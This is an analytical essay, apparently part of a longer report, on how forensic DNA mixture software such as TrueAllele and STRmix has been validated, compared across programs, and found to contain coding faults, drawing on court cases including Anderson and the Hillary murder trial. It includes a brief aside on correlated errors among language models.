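The false-inclusion rate of 0.005% that Bove cited in *Anderson* comes from *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence*. Virginia's state laboratory had adopted stricter rules for reading mixtures by eye, and in 2011 it identified 375 cases in which those rules gave a weaker result or no result. The laboratory sent evidence from some of its cases to Cybergenetics, which reported on 92 items from 72 cases. TrueAllele linked a person to the evidence in 101 comparisons.

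Perlin and colleagues compared each of those 101 results with 10,000 simulated people from each of three populations to find out how often the program would implicate a stranger. Of the 3.03 million comparisons, 133 (0.0044%) gave a ratio above 1. Of those 133 ratios, 33 reached 10, five reached 100, and the highest was about 6,000.

These were real cases, so nobody knew who had contributed DNA, and the study could not count false exclusions. Perlin and colleagues argued that a program that so rarely implicates strangers must usually be right about the people it implicates. They also noted that older manual methods agreed with it on the clearer samples. These arguments offer some reassurance, but they are partly circular because they rely on the program's own results.

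Their test of accuracy was weaker. They expected the logarithms of the ratios to be spread evenly over their range and found no significant departure from that, but the logarithms would have been spread just as evenly if every ratio had been a thousand times too large. The Virginia laboratory also ran a study on samples with known contributors. Slides on Cybergenetics' website list 17 samples from one person, 18 mixtures of two people, 14 of three and seven of four.

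Bove records that at the *Anderson* hearing, Perlin contrasted the 0.005% with an error rate of 2% to 6% for manual comparisons. The two figures may not measure the same thing. The 0.005% covers only the chance that a simulated stranger resembles a contributor, not contamination, switched samples or any other mistake made before the data reach the program.

Moretti, Just and colleagues (2017) report in *Internal validation of STRmix™ for the interpretation of single source and mixed DNA profiles* that the FBI tested STRmix on 277 DNA mixtures from two to five people, in a range of proportions and amounts. They also compared the program's answers with manual interpretation and found that, with few exceptions, the likelihood ratios were what an analyst would expect. This comparison is a useful check on simple mixtures, but it carries much less weight for the mixtures that laboratories bought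 the software to handle, because analysts have no reliable expectation about those.

*Internal validation of STRmix™* (Bright, Richards and colleagues, 2018) pooled 2,825 mixtures of three to six people from 31 laboratories. Staff at the New Zealand institute that helped to develop STRmix ran the program with each laboratory's own settings. They entered the number of contributors that each laboratory had estimated from the peaks, because the true number is never known in a real case. Analysts had recognised only 36% of the five-person mixtures as coming from five people.

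About 20 million comparisons with simulated non-contributors produced twenty ratios above 10,000. The highest was 505,924, for a three-person mixture.

False exclusions happened mainly when the laboratory had underestimated the number of contributors. If a five-person mixture shows eight alleles at a locus and the analyst enters four contributors, each of the four must have two different alleles. STRmix therefore excludes a real contributor who has two copies of one allele. Overestimating the number has a milder effect. When the testers set STRmix to assume one person too many, true contributors' ratios generally fell and false inclusions with small ratios became more common.

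Other false exclusions came from human error, such as a laboratory supplying the wrong reference profile, or from two alleles too close in length for the instrument to separate. Bright and colleagues corrected the human errors, recalculated the ratios, and ignored the loci where alleles had merged. This makes sense in a study of software, but it means the published results don't show how often a working laboratory would report the wrong answer.

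### Why large ratios should be rare for non-contributors

Bright and colleagues judged their results by two rules. The average ratio for non-contributors should be about 1, and an unrelated non-contributor should get a ratio of *x* or more at most once in *x* comparisons.

The first rule holds because the program calculates the bottom of the fraction by averaging over everyone the unknown person might be. Each ratio compares one person with the population average, so the ratios average 1. In the simple mixture of alleles A, B, C and D, 2% of people are CD and get a ratio of 50, while everyone else gets 0, so the average is 0.02 × 50 = 1. Programs also correct for shared ancestry, which changes the average slightly.

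The second rule follows from the first. Ratios are never negative, so if a share *p* of non-contributors get a ratio of at least *x*, the average for all non-contributors is at least *p* × *x*. Since that average is 1, *p* cannot be more than 1/*x*. For example, at most one non-contributor in a million can get a ratio of a million or higher.

The results from the 31 laboratories were far inside this limit. In 20 million comparisons, the rule allows 2,000 ratios above 10,000, and there were 20. The average ratio was also low, at about 0.12. Bright and colleagues explain that the people who would have raised it are so rare that none were in the sample. With ten loci like the one above, the whole average comes from the one person in 10^17 who would get a ratio of 10^17, and a test on 20 million simulated people would almost certainly miss that person.

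A program can pass this test even if it assumes the wrong drop-out rate. In the faint sample that showed only A, B and C, the victim was AB. If the program assumes a 20% chance of drop-out, it gives a ratio of 12.5 to people who are AC or BC, 15 to people who are CC, and 2.5 to people who have C and an allele missing from the sample. The average ratio, weighted by how common each genotype is, is 1. If the program assumes 2% instead, the ratios become about 18.9, 19.2 and 0.4, and they still average 1.

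At most one of those drop-out rates can be right, but tests on simulated non-contributors cannot show which. The program divides by an average over the same population from which the testers draw their simulated people, so the ratios average 1 whichever rate it assumes. New York's FST would also have passed this test, despite its undisclosed step, because ratios that ignore a locus still average 1.

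Tests on true contributors can show that 2% is too low, because at that value too many of them get a ratio below 1. A computer can quickly simulate another million strangers, but a laboratory has to make more mixtures to get more true contributors.

### The evidence needed for one in 146 trillion

In *Anderson*, Bove accepted that TrueAllele's error rate was very low. The figures before him included Perlin's estimate that, for a ratio as large as 11.5 trillion, the rate was about one in 146 trillion, which no test could have measured by counting errors.

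Suppose a test makes *N* independent comparisons and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pN* is about 3. An error rate higher than 3/*N* would therefore produce at least one error in more than 95% of such tests, so statisticians treat 3/*N* as the highest rate reasonably consistent with the result.

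| Independent comparisons with no errors | Highest error rate they allow |
|---|---|
| 3.03 million (the Virginia study's total) | 1 in 1 million |
| 20 million (the 31-laboratory study's total) | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 9 billion (a total cited for STRmix) | 1 in 3 billion |
| 34.5 trillion | 1 in 11.5 trillion |
| 438 trillion | 1 in 146 trillion |

An "error" in this table must mean a very large ratio for a non-contributor, because the first two studies found smaller ratios for non-contributors. Even the 9 billion comparisons cited for STRmix are almost 4,000 times too few to directly support a rate of one in 11.5 trillion.

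Perlin's figure must therefore depend on the statistical model. It is consistent with the 1/*x* rule, which allows a rate of at most one in 11.5 trillion, and it may well be right for unrelated strangers. Perlin also pointed out that false inclusions in the Virginia study became rarer as the ratio rose. But the highest ratio for any false inclusion in that study was about 6,000, and 11.5 trillion is nearly two billion times larger.

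Importance sampling lets testers study such extremes without trillions of comparisons. They simulate people who will get high ratios, then count each one as a tiny fraction of a person to correct for how rare such people are. In the ten-locus example, a tester would simulate someone who is CD at every locus, see a ratio of 10^17, and count that person as 10^−17 of a person. Butler and colleagues quote a 2024 article in which John Buckleton and others explain that calibrating a ratio of a billion takes either more than a billion non-contributor tests or importance sampling. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* lists six studies that tested STRmix by importance sampling or with very large numbers of non-contributors.

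Importance sampling is a good way to calculate how often an unrelated person would resemble a contributor by chance. However, the tiny fractions it produces come from the population model, so it can't test whether that model describes the people who might have left the DNA.

### Relatives

The 1/*x* rule assumes that the non-contributor is unrelated to the real contributors. Suppose the real contributor is CD at ten loci and each allele has a frequency of a tenth. A stranger has a 2% chance of being CD at any one locus, but the contributor's full brother has a chance of about 30%, because they inherited their alleles from the same parents. The brother would be CD at all ten loci about once in 140,000 times. If he were, a program that compared him with unrelated people would report a ratio of about 10^17.

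A laboratory poster from Signature Science (2025) reports a small test that shows how much relatives in a mixture can affect STRmix's results. When analysts entered the true number of contributors, 13 of 230 comparisons with non-contributors (5.7%) were false inclusions. When they entered the number the peaks suggested, there was only one false inclusion, but false exclusions rose from 5 to 22 out of 125 comparisons with true contributors.

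A rate of 5.7% is more than a thousand times the 0.005% in the Virginia study. The testers chose difficult samples, so their figure should not be applied to ordinary cases. The Virginia figure is also misleading if the defendant's brother could have handled the gun. If someone asks, an analyst can calculate a second ratio with a brother as the alternative source.

### Millions of comparisons from a few mixtures

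The 3/*N* rule assumes that comparisons are independent, and most of these aren't. If a program misreads a mixture, the mistake carries over into every comparison with that mixture, so comparing it with another 10,000 simulated people doesn't give the program a new chance to fail.

The 3.03 million comparisons in the Virginia study came from at most 92 pieces of evidence. The 2,825 mixtures in the STRmix study came from only 351 different combinations of people, and one laboratory produced 69 of its three-person mixtures from two combinations. A later STRmix project generated more than 61 million likelihood ratios from 115 mixtures by combining them with eight laboratories' settings and many simulated people. The project is described in slides hosted by ISHI (2022), a conference on DNA identification.

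The relevant sample size depends on the kind of error. Twenty million simulated people is a large sample for measuring chance resemblances between strangers. The number of mixtures matters more for detecting a flaw in how the program handles a particular kind of mixture. If none of 2,825 independent mixtures had shown such a flaw, the highest failure rate consistent with that result would be about one in 940. With 351 mixtures, it would be about one in 120. The five-person mixtures came from only 14 combinations of people, and 14 trials without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of about one in five.

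Those last figures are too pessimistic, because mixtures from the same people can differ in important ways. Diluting a sample causes additional alleles to drop out, and changing the proportions hides different peaks. The effective number of trials is between the number of combinations and the number of mixtures, which is far below 20 million.

### PCAST's limits and the developers' reply

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) had raised this problem in 2016. It accepted that published studies supported the software for mixtures of three people, as long as the person of interest had contributed at least 20% of the DNA. Few studies tested mixtures of four or five people, and those often used DNA from only a few sets of people. PCAST wanted more studies, done by or with researchers who had "no stake in the outcome".

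Bright and colleagues wrote their study in reply to PCAST. They argued that PCAST had overlooked a large amount of unpublished testing, which laboratories had to do before using the software but which journals usually rejected because it wasn't new. In 2,293 of their 2,825 mixtures, at least one person had contributed less than 20% of the DNA. They found that the amount of DNA from a person affected the ratio more than that person's share did, so a fixed 20% limit may have been the wrong kind.

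This is a strong answer for three-person and four-person mixtures. It is weaker for five-person mixtures, because only 98 mixtures were analysed as having five contributors. The six-person mixtures all came from one laboratory and were analysed as mixtures of fewer people.

The reply also met the request for independence only in part. The developers didn't make or select the samples, and they state that they left no data out of the results, but they ran the program and helped write the paper. Of the 31 laboratories, 28 were already using STRmix in casework and the other three were preparing to. A laboratory that has used a program in hundreds of prosecutions has a considerable stake in whether it works.

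### What NIST changed between 2021 and 2024

NIST published a draft of its review in June 2021, received 63 sets of written comments, and published the final version in December 2024. Bove compared the two versions in *Anderson* because another federal appeals court had relied on the draft earlier that year in *United States v. Russell*. The trial judge in *Russell* had admitted STRmix evidence without a reliability hearing, and the appeals court held that this error wasn't harmless.

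The final version omits the draft's concern that there were no "established and accepted criteria" for complex mixtures with little DNA. It adds the conclusion that probabilistic genotyping is the best available tool for interpreting mixtures, provided that tests on known samples support its use on samples as complex as those in real cases.

NIST kept its main criticism, that outsiders had too little public data to assess how reliable the programs are. Butler and colleagues had found twenty public summaries of laboratories' internal tests, but some didn't make clear how many samples the laboratory had used. Many showed the results only as graphs, without the individual ratios.

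Several laboratories replied that outside auditors had already reviewed their studies, and they invited NIST's scientists to look at the data privately. Butler and colleagues declined, writing that a private inspection would only replace trust in the laboratory with trust in NIST. They also noted that auditors check whether a laboratory has done each required type of study but cannot assess how well the program performed.

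NIST's criticism concerns missing evidence and does not show that the programs are inaccurate. The unpublished tests may be excellent, but a judge who hears that a laboratory has validated its software usually cannot find out how the software performed on samples like the one in the case. Butler and colleagues consider that the important question and reject using an overall reliability figure to answer it. A low average error rate across many samples could hide a much higher rate for four-person mixtures with very little DNA.

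They propose that laboratories publish a standard set of details for every test, including the ratio, the true and assumed numbers of contributors, the amount and condition of the DNA, and whether the person being compared had contributed. A defence expert could then pick out the results for samples like the defendant's and count the errors. That would be far quicker than the months of work Keith Inman faced in the Caneiro case.

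Bove was less concerned, because federal law has never made outside review a condition of reliability and TrueAllele had been peer reviewed. But peer review is a weaker check than that suggests, because a journal's reviewers judge the manuscript they are given, and Butler and colleagues found that published articles on DNA mixtures often lacked the data needed to check their claims.

### Who runs the tests

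Perlin was involved in seven of TrueAllele's eight peer-reviewed studies, which is a reason for caution but doesn't invalidate them. A developer knows how to run the program properly, and false inclusions are hard to hide from co-authors at a state laboratory. The greater risk is in judgement calls, such as which samples to include and when to run the program again.

The Virginia study involved several such decisions. After a first operator processed a case, a more experienced one reviewed the results and could repeat the analysis with different assumptions or more computing time. A scientist then selected a representative result from the runs that agreed. Perlin and colleagues based this selection on the evidence alone, without looking at how well the result matched a suspect, which is a good protection against bias. But the people who ran TrueAllele in this study were those who know it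 best, and a police laboratory with newly trained staff might do worse.

Buckleton, Jo-Anne Bright and Duncan Taylor, who all helped develop STRmix, also co-authored both the FBI study and the 31-laboratory study of the program. The US National Institute of Justice, a government research agency, paid for part of the 31-laboratory study. Government money reduces the commercial pressure on a study, but this grant did not put anyone without a stake in charge of the analysis.

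*DNAmix 2021* was a large independent study of how consistently laboratories interpret DNA mixtures. In *United States v. Lewis*, a federal case about STRmix, a neutral special master reported to the court. A special master can judge the existing studies without favouring either side, but this review doesn't add any samples to them.

Laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which an outside company sends them samples or data and withholds the answers until they reply. These test the analyst as well as the software. Butler and colleagues say most of them are too easy because they use plenty of DNA from one or two people. Tests designed for probabilistic genotyping began in 2022. One included a four-person mixture with missing alleles, which participants assumed came from three, four or five people. Seven of the results excluded someone whose DNA was in the mixture.

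Harder proficiency tests would answer several objections to validation studies. An outside organisation could make mixtures from many different people, include some relatives, keep the answers secret and publish every result. The developers could still run their own programs, but they would no longer choose the samples or decide which results to correct.

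## Comparisons between programs when the answer is unknown

Tests on known samples show how often a program goes wrong, but they can't show whether it is wrong about the gun in a particular case. The closest available check on a single result is a second expert or a second program. If the two answers are far apart, at least one deserves less trust, but two close answers may both be sound or may both contain the same mistake.

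### When most laboratories included the wrong person

The first comparisons were between human experts. Since 1997, NIST has asked many laboratories to analyze the same DNA mixtures. *NIST Interlaboratory Studies on DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Coble, 2015) lists 69 laboratories in the 2005 exercise, MIX05, which used four two-person cases. MIX13, in 2013, had 108 laboratories and five cases, with up to four people in a mixture. NIST sent data files instead of DNA, so any differences came from interpretation, not laboratory work.

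According to slides by Butler (2018), the 108 laboratories' answers spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, but the laboratories were working under different rules.

In the fifth MIX13 case, most laboratories agreed on the wrong answer. Of the 108 laboratories, 74 included suspect C, who had contributed no DNA to the mixture. NIST had made this error likely by building C's profile from the real contributors' alleles. It had also used roughly equal amounts of DNA from four people who had at most four alleles between them at any locus, so the mixture looked as if it came from fewer people.

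Every analyst who checks whether each of a suspect's alleles appears among the peaks will include C, so repeating that check adds no evidence that C contributed. An outsider who knew only that 74 laboratories agreed would wrongly have been very confident that C did. NIST chose this case because it was difficult, so 74 out of 108 is not an error rate for ordinary casework.

### Three programs on the same mixture

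*A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix* (Buckleton, Susik and colleagues, 2023) compares the results of three programs on the MIX13 data. The programs are STRmix, EuroForMix, which is free and has public code, and a research program by Mateusz Susik, one of the co-authors. In the first case, a two-person mixture that included a known victim, all three produced a likelihood ratio for the suspect of between 1.4 and 1.5 times 10^20. In the fifth case, their results differed. That mixture had four contributors, but each program assumed three because nothing in the data reveals the fourth.

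| Suspect in the fifth case | STRmix | Susik's program | EuroForMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (contributed) | 2,800 | 2,400 | 1.8 billion |
| B (contributed) | 2,100 | 41 | 2.4 billion |
| C (did not contribute) | 1 in 1.7 billion | 1 in 460 million | 1.5 million |

The main cause is how each program handles unmeasured quantities, such as each person's share of the DNA. EuroForMix, as laboratories usually run it, looks for the values that best fit the peaks, once assuming that the suspect contributed and again assuming that he didn't. STRmix averages over all the plausible values.

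Choosing between the best fit and an average can change which side the result favours. Suppose there are two possible sets of shares, equally plausible in advance. If the suspect contributed, the peaks have a probability of 0.12 under the first set and almost zero under the second. If he didn't, the probability is 0.10 under both. Taking the best fit for each hypothesis gives a ratio of 0.12/0.10, or 1.2, which slightly favours the suspect having contributed. Averaging over the two sets gives 0.06/0.10, or 0.6, which counts against it.

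Something similar happened with C. When EuroForMix assumed he was a contributor, it divided the DNA almost equally among three people. Without him, it attributed nearly all the DNA to two people, in a ratio of about two to one, and practically none to the third.

Two of the three programs, STRmix and Susik's, agreed about C, but Susik's uses a near copy of STRmix's biological model with a different method of random sampling. Their agreement is good evidence that STRmix's sampling works, but very little evidence about whether the model they share is right.

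Buckleton and colleagues include three of STRmix's developers, but the program didn't perform very well on this mixture even by their figures. They report a test with 10,000 invented people, each made from the true contributors' alleles. EuroForMix gave a likelihood ratio above 1 for 99.98% of them, and STRmix did so for 41%. A laboratory that ran both programs on such a sample would often have gotten ratios above 1 from both for someone whose DNA wasn't in it.

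### The five programs in *Anderson*

Before the hearing in *Anderson*, Cybergenetics ran other programs on the profiles from the gun. Bove wrote that each gave a ratio "similar" to TrueAllele's and counted this as testing. Perlin published the figures in Forensic Magazine.

| Program | Likelihood ratio for Anderson |
|---|---|
| likeLTD 5.5 | 1,710 |
| Lab Retriever | 2,300 |
| LRmix | 111 million |
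| likeLTD 6.3 | 2.56 trillion |
| TrueAllele | 11.5 trillion |
| EuroForMix | 17.2 trillion |

Only two of the five ratios are close to TrueAllele's, and the lowest is almost seven billion times smaller. That lowest ratio is about the size of the one in *Jones*. A suspect with a ratio that small could still be unlikely to be the contributor if the other evidence was weak.

The three lowest figures come from programs that ignore peak heights. A program that uses less of the evidence should usually give a weaker result for a true contributor, so the gap isn't evidence that TrueAllele was wrong. *Authors response* (Hahn, 2023) cites an earlier comparison in which the programs that use peak heights, including EuroForMix and STRmix, performed similarly. The check therefore supports the claim that the data favour Anderson having contributed, and two programs support a ratio in the trillions.

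The comparison also covered only one person. Nobody reported running the same programs on a few thousand strangers to see how often all of them would implicate someone who had never touched the gun. And every program started from the state laboratory's data, so none could have detected a contaminated swab.

### The Hillary case

The best-known disagreement between programs arose in a murder case. In October 2011 someone strangled 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in Potsdam, New York. Prosecutors charged Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother and briefly lived with the family. According to *The People of the State of New York against Oral Nicholas Hillary* (Catena, 2016), the state police laboratory excluded Hillary from every sample it could compare except scrapings from under the boy's fingernails, for which it could neither include nor exclude him.

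The laboratory asked Cybergenetics to run TrueAllele, and the result was inconclusive. *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, 2023) quotes an email in which Perlin explained that, at best, the evidence from different loci cancelled out, giving a likelihood ratio near 1, and that most runs came out clearly against Hillary.

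The prosecution then turned to John Buckleton, who used STRmix. STRmix's *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* gives his ratio as 526,000 in favour of Hillary being a contributor, with a lower bound of 335,000.

Much of the dispute was about very small peaks. Buckleton ignored any peak below 50 units, the height the state laboratory had validated. Above that line, eleven alleles matched Hillary and none was left unexplained. Perlin (2016), in *STRmix v. Buckleton*, replied that some peaks between 30 and 50 units did not come from Hillary, and that STRmix would exclude him if Buckleton lowered the threshold to 30. He gave no likelihood ratio for such a run. He also objected that the boy's DNA outweighed the other person's by about 250 to 1, when published tests of STRmix had covered ratios only up to 25 to 1. STRmix's own account puts the imbalance at about 100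 to 1, still well outside that range.

Buckleton had to choose other settings too, because the state laboratory had never tested STRmix on its own equipment. He borrowed values from other laboratories and set the rate of stray peaks to zero. Catena noted that a higher rate would have helped Hillary. Catena excluded the STRmix result because of the missing laboratory tests, not because the two programs disagreed. He accepted that scientists generally regard STRmix as reliable. He acquitted Hillary in September 2016 (Cybergenetics, *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge*, 2016). Since the DNA result was never in evidence, the acquittal doesn't show which program was right.

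In this case, the prosecution went to STRmix after TrueAllele had failed to help, and it planned to show the jury the STRmix figure. If a party can try several programs and present the result it prefers, having more programs makes a misleading result more likely. A second program is a useful check only if both sides see every result.

### The drug case

In a later federal case in California, both programs' results pointed away from the defendant, but by very different amounts. Police had found drugs in a plastic bag with a faint mixture of DNA on it. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) reports that STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of the defendant not having contributed, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. The prosecution wanted the judge to exclude the DNA evidence. Thompson says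 in *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (2023) that he had worked as a consultant for the prosecution.

Both programs reached the same conclusion, as their developers pointed out, but the difference between their results could have decided the case. If the other evidence made the odds 100 to 1 that the defendant's DNA was on the bag, STRmix's result would reduce those odds to about 4 to 1, while TrueAllele's lowest figure would make them about 12,000 to 1 that it wasn't.

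In their commentary on Thompson's article, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) attributed the programs' different results to their input. TrueAllele had used 210 peaks, while STRmix, with its threshold at 40 units, had used 24. Perlin, Butt and Wilson reran STRmix at different thresholds, as did Kalafut and colleagues, who include Buckleton.

| STRmix threshold | Peaks used | Ratio for the defendant | Who ran it |
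|---|---|---|---|
| 90 units | 11 | 1 in 3.35 | Perlin, Butt and Wilson |
| 40 units | 24 | 1 in 24 | The laboratory in the case |
| 25 units | about 35 | 1 in 125,000 | Kalafut and colleagues |
| 20 units | 38 | 1 in 30.5 million | Perlin, Butt and Wilson |
| 10 units | 54 | 1 in 4.8 million | Perlin, Butt and Wilson |

The threshold explains most of the gap. Perlin, Butt and Wilson also concluded that more data gives more information. Their figures only partly support this, since 54 peaks gave a weaker result than 38. A faint peak may be a real allele or an artefact, and including an artefact makes the answer worse even if it moves the answer closer to TrueAllele's.

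Thompson thought the threshold explained only part of the gap. He traced it locus by locus to differences in the models and in the estimated shares of DNA, and to an "ad hoc" rule that TrueAllele applied at some loci. Perlin, Butt and Wilson answered that the rule came from a validation study.

Thompson also recommended that analysts rerun faint samples with different thresholds and numbers of contributors, to see whether the result changes much. Kalafut and colleagues objected strongly. When they assumed three contributors instead of two at 25 units, the ratio went from 1 in 125,000 to 1 in 20. An analyst who follows Thompson's advice could get a dozen ratios, have no way of knowing which is best, and be strongly tempted to pick one.

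Their worry is reasonable, but it is a better reason to fix the list of reruns in advance than to report a single figure. A jury that hears "1 in 24" would want to know that a defensible change of setting turns it into one in many thousands. Kalafut and colleagues are right that the reruns can't show which figure to believe. They borrow an analogy from the forensic scientist Charles Berger, in which two weather forecasters disagree. The disagreement shows only that forecasts can differ, and we need the forecasters' records to choose between them.

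### Comparisons on many samples

Several groups have compared programs on collections of samples. In a NIST study, *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021) ran STRmix and EuroForMix on the same 428 mixtures, made with DNA from 22 people whose profiles were known. They examined every case where the two programs' likelihood ratios differed by a factor of a thousand or more. They concluded that a second program of similar quality is a useful extra diagnostic, especially for faint samples.

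In their data, STRmix gave a ratio of zero, a complete exclusion, to two people who had contributed. Buckleton and colleagues attributed the study's anomalous STRmix results to a mutation that interfered with the copying of an allele, and to a very poor copying reaction. EuroForMix tolerates such problems better because it adjusts its estimates to accommodate the suspect. That flexibility produced a misleading result for suspect C, but in these two cases, a laboratory using both programs would have had a reason to recheck the exclusions.

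*DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review of methods for separating mixtures, says that the two programs' ratios for mixtures generally fall within a factor of ten of each other. But according to Buckleton and colleagues, German forensic scientists saw ratios from four programs differ by four orders of magnitude on the same samples, and partly for that reason advised laboratories to call any ratio below a million inconclusive. The threshold protects people whom a program weakly implicates, but it also discards weak evidence that might help a defendant.

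The choice of user can affect the result as much as the choice of program. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* describes an exercise in which different people ran LRmix on the same DNA mixture and got likelihood ratios from 2,600 to 320 trillion, mainly because they chose different settings.

In *The impact of considering different numbers of contributors in identification problems*, Costa, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 152 pairs of samples from old Portuguese police cases, where the true answer is unknown, changing only the number of contributors by adding one to the expert's estimate. EuroForMix's ratio changed by less than a factor of ten in 97% of cases. STRmix's ratio changed by a factor of more than 10,000 in 4% of the mixtures that experts had assigned to two people and 13% of those assigned to three. In the most extreme case, STRmix's ratio fell from about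 2 × 10^22 to 6.5 million.

Without known answers, the study by Costa and colleagues can measure how stable a program is but not how accurate, so it does not show that EuroForMix is better. A program that barely reacts to an extra contributor may be robust, or changes in its other estimates may be masking the problem. Costa and colleagues also ran STRmix only once on most samples, and they acknowledge that some of the largest jumps may have come from random walks that had not settled.

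### Errors that programs share

The usual argument for a second program is that two independent programs are unlikely to make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether a simplified missile-defence system should fire an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

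Six of the programs never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 130 of the million inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, so different students made mistakes in the same places without copying each other's work.

We can't use student programs from the 1980s to estimate how often DNA programs fail together, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose each of two programs wrongly implicates a stranger in one mixture in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will do so in one mixture in a million. If instead a tenth of each program's errors come from a shared source, such as a biological assumption or a faulty input file, both will be wrong in about one mixture in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

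Adding more programs doesn't solve this. Five independent programs would all be wrong on one mixture in 10^15, but if all five share a weakness, the rate stays at about one in 10,000.

Shared inputs have already affected research on these programs. Buckleton and colleagues report that three studies comparing STRmix with other software all used data with some stutter peaks missing, although the programs are designed for data that includes them. They think the missing peaks produced some outliers but did not cause the main difference between STRmix and EuroForMix. Agreement among the three studies could not have revealed that the peaks were missing.

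A second program is therefore best at catching mistakes that only one program makes. Someone who compared FST with another program locus by locus would probably have noticed that FST was dropping loci. The same comparison would not reveal a switched tube, and it might miss a wrong number of contributors if the analyst entered the same number into both programs.

AI models are also similar to one another, since developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common,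 but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The paper also found that these shared errors distort results when one model judges another. Better models make fewer mistakes, so asking a second one is still worthwhile, but a reviewer who can't follow the answer shouldn't calculate the chance that both are wrong by multiplying their error rates, because that assumes their errors are independent.

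## Errors that surfaced in everyday use

Some faults were found only after laboratories and police began using the programs and machines in real cases. The coding errors found in STRmix mostly changed likelihood ratios by small amounts. Two problems outside the code cast doubt on far more cases. A police sergeant in New Jersey allegedly skipped a step when calibrating breath-testing machines, and a Massachusetts state office withheld records of failed calibrations.

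### Two different answers in Queensland

In December 2014, staff at Queensland Health in Australia noticed that STRmix had given slightly different ratios for the same person and the same DNA in an ordinary run and in a database search. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (Buckleton, Bright and colleagues, 2022) explains that the sample was a three-person mixture in which the analyst had assumed one known contributor.

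The fault was in every version before 2.0.6, but it appeared only when the analyst assumed a known contributor, compared a suspect, and still had at least one unknown contributor left who could have the same profile as the known one. This unusual combination tended to occur when the analyst had entered too many contributors, a mistake the developers had accidentally encouraged by suggesting that too many was safer than too few. They released a corrected version within two weeks.

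STRmix (2016) estimated that the usual effect was about a factor of ten in either direction. The South Australian laboratory found 15 affected calculations among about 17,000, and the New Zealand laboratory found seven profiles that needed review among about 3,700. In all 22 cases, the corrected ratio was lower, so the program had overstated the evidence against the suspect. The largest change the developers published was a drop from about 12.6 million to about 500,000. Some of that difference may come from random variation between runs.

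Queensland had 60 potentially affected cases, probably because its analysts more often encountered the conditions that triggered the fault. Buckleton and colleagues report that the ratio changed slightly in 23 of them and stayed the same in 37. A year earlier, STRmix's developers had counted 24 reissued statements, some with the same ratio as before. By either count, the American Civil Liberties Union was wrong to tell the *Pickett* court that the fault had created false results in 60 cases. The developers say that the laboratory corrected the statements before the cases reached court.

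The fault may have changed a result even where the reported statement stayed the same, because Australian laboratories report any ratio above 100 billion as 100 billion. If the program gave 20 trillion when it should have given 2 trillion, the original and corrected statements would both say 100 billion. This does not harm the defendant, but it makes the fault look rarer than it was.

Buckleton and colleagues doubt that a code review would have found this fault, and think testing would probably have missed it too. Both likelihood ratios, 12.6 million and 500,000, are above 1, as they should be for a true contributor.

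### STRmix's other faults

STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, last updated in May 2024, lists fifteen coding faults that could affect a reported ratio. The first made the program count the suspect's alleles twice in a formula that corrects for shared ancestry. An outside laboratory found the fault by repeating the calculations by hand.

Another fault depended on the time of day. STRmix's random walk needs a starting number, which the program calculated by multiplying the day, hour, minute and second. Between midnight and 1 a.m. the hour is zero, so the product was zero and every run started from the same number. An analyst who repeated a run within that hour to check whether the answer was stable would have got the same random choices again.

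A third fault was a counter that could not go above about 2.15 billion. Most runs that passed the limit stopped with an error message, but a few finished with a wrong ratio, usually too low. The developers fixed this in the 2.3 series, then accidentally undid the fix, and the fault remained in every version from 2.4 to 2.7.0.

That range includes version 2.5.11, which Bode used in the Caneiro case. The fault probably explains Paul Martin's concern about very large numbers in that version. The developers had already listed it when he commented, but his comment is some evidence that a careful reader can spot this kind of fault.

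Caneiro's experts found no bugs, but the developers' list includes at least two in version 2.5.11 and at least one in an optional function of version 2.8.0. Nobody showed that any of these bugs affected Caneiro's samples. But if the experts didn't identify bugs that the developers had already published, their failure to find new ones is weak evidence that there were none.

### Recalculating the result in a spreadsheet

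Steven Myers, a criminologist at the California Department of Justice, found three faults in STRmix without reading its code. John Buckleton testified in the Caneiro case that Myers had used Microsoft Excel to repeat every calculation STRmix performed on individual samples. Myers could do this because STRmix's standard output shows each step.

Someone repeating the calculation starts with the same peaks and settings, applies the published formulas and compares each intermediate number with the program's. The first mismatch shows roughly where the fault is. This method works on a real sample whose contributors are unknown, and it can reveal a 10% error as easily as a millionfold one.

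Lemieux relied on Myers's work to reject the defence's claim that nobody can check STRmix's results independently. He was right about the arithmetic, although he acknowledged that checking could take a long time. But a spreadsheet that uses the same formulas will also reproduce any mistake in them. If the laboratory has set the rate of stray peaks too low, Excel and STRmix will both produce the same wrong ratio.

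Lemieux also wrote that tests on known samples had revealed every coding error in STRmix, which doesn't fit the developers' count. Of the fourteen faults known by 2021, people noticed three in use and found eleven by calculating intermediate results a second way. Some of that recalculation took place during validation, when laboratories do run known samples, but testers found the faults because the two calculations disagreed, and they didn't need to know whose DNA was in the sample. Elsewhere in the opinion, Lemieux himself credited Myers's recalculations. A judge who accepts Lemieux's mistaken claim may think that a large validation study would catch a tenfold error.

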